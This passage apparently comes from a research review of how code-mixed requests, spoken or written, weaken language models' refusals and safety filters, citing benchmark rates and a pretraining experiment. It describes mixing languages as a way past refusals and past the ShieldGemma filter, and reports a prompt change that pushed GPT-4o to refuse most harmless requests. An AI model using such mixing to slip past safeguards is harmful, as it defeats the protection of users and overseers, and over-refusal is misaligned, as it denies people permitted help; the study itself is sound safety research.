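The newest of these tests, *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026), uses speech. It converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests into synthetic audio in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, and in mixtures of all ten pairs. GPT-4o wrote the mixtures and native speakers checked them. It tested nine models, including GPT-4o's audio version and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives average rates for the harmful requests.

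| Language of the request | Refused | Off-topic reply | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| English and another language | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

All five languages have a lot of text online, but refusal still fell by 12 points when spoken requests mixed two languages other than English. Having plenty of text in each language therefore does not guarantee that models will refuse mixed-language requests as often.

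The single-language average includes English, usually the safest language, which makes the drop in refusals look larger than it is. But even if the models had refused every English request, their average refusal rate in the other four languages would be 76.9%, 7 points higher than for requests that mix those languages. The effect is clearest in GPT-4o. It gave harmful answers to 6.8% of single-language requests, and therefore to at most 8.5% of those in the four languages other than English, but to 16.8% of requests that mixed two of those four.

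The models clearly understood less when requests mixed languages other than English. The share of harmless requests that they answered fell from 70.9% in one language to 55.7% in these mixtures, while off-topic replies rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that poorer comprehension alone should have reduced harmful answers, yet harmful answers increased.

This is a good argument that incomprehension does not explain all of the lost refusals, though it does explain a large part of them. About three fifths became off-topic replies, and the rest became harmful answers. A model may also understand enough of a request to answer it but miss the part that makes it dangerous, and the harmless requests could not show this.

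Telling the nine models to restate unclear requests in English and check the user's intent before replying reduced harmful answers in seven of them. However, it also raised GPT-4o's refusal rate on the harmless requests from 10.8% to 89.3%.

### Which explanation fits best?

The speech test is the only one of these studies that separates comprehension from safety, but the role of comprehension probably depends on how people mix languages. Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in the Mix* that models understood English text less well when it contained foreign words, but often understood other languages better when the text contained some English. Adding English to a Hindi request might therefore make the model better at both recognizing harm and carrying out the request.

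The idea that models rely on cues they learned in English has some support. In the speech test, mixtures that included English were almost as safe as single languages. But English dominates both pretraining and safety data, so this result doesn't show which of the two provides the protection. Banerjee and colleagues' word translations are also evidence against the simplest form of the idea.

Nobody has isolated the effect of unusual token sequences on refusal. If they weakened refusal by themselves, inserting a few foreign words into an English sentence should weaken it at least as much as mixing the languages grammatically. In Mistral, inserting words weakened refusal somewhat less, but it also changed fewer words.

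Grading errors are a concern because *PolyGuard* (2025) reports that most automated safety classifiers become less accurate on code-mixed text. But such errors are unlikely to explain the drop in refusals in the speech test. Human raters agreed with the grader on only 76.7% of replies to mixtures of German and Italian, but most disagreements were over whether a reply was harmful or off-topic. So the rise in harmful answers is less certain than the fall in refusals.

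### Natural and artificial mixing

Natural and artificial mixtures have given different results. The artificial ten-language mixtures raised unsafe response rates above English in all six models with detailed results, while the natural Kazakh-Russian mixtures were the worst condition for only one model in four. GPT-4o was in both tests, and its unsafe response rate nearly doubled from English to the ten-language mixture but was lower for the Kazakh-Russian mixture than for Russian alone. The two tests used different requests and languages, so naturalness may not explain the difference. No study has tested the same model on natural and artificial mixtures of the same requests.

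Natural mixing can still make safety filters fail. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected mixed-language prompts that participants had written for image generators. The filter ShieldGemma flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in English translation. For 2.13% of all prompts, it flagged the translation but missed the mixed-language original. These misses make up more than a fifth of the prompts it flagged in English.

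### Adding mixed text to pretraining

If refusal fails on mixed-language requests because mixed-language text is rare, developers could add more of that text to pretraining. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs*, tried this while adapting a small Qwen 2 model to Korean. They first trained it on a billion tokens of text that mixed Korean and English words, then on a billion with alternating Korean and English sentences, and finally on a billion with the two languages separate. They compared it with a model that had continued pretraining only on separate Korean and English text.

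| Request | Unsafe, separate text only | Unsafe, mixed text first | Understood, separate text only | Understood, mixed text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.3% | 27.0% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| Korean | 34.8% | 34.1% | 84.7% | 86.7% |
| Mixture | 38.6% | 35.2% | 80.3% | 85.4% |

The model pretrained on mixed-language text had better comprehension of mixed-language requests, and its unsafe response rate on them was 3.4 points lower. With 315 requests, that is about 11 fewer harmful answers, which could easily be due to chance. Its refusal rate on these requests rose only from 68.2% to 70.1%. These results suggest that mixed-language pretraining text helps comprehension, but they are weak evidence that it improves refusal.
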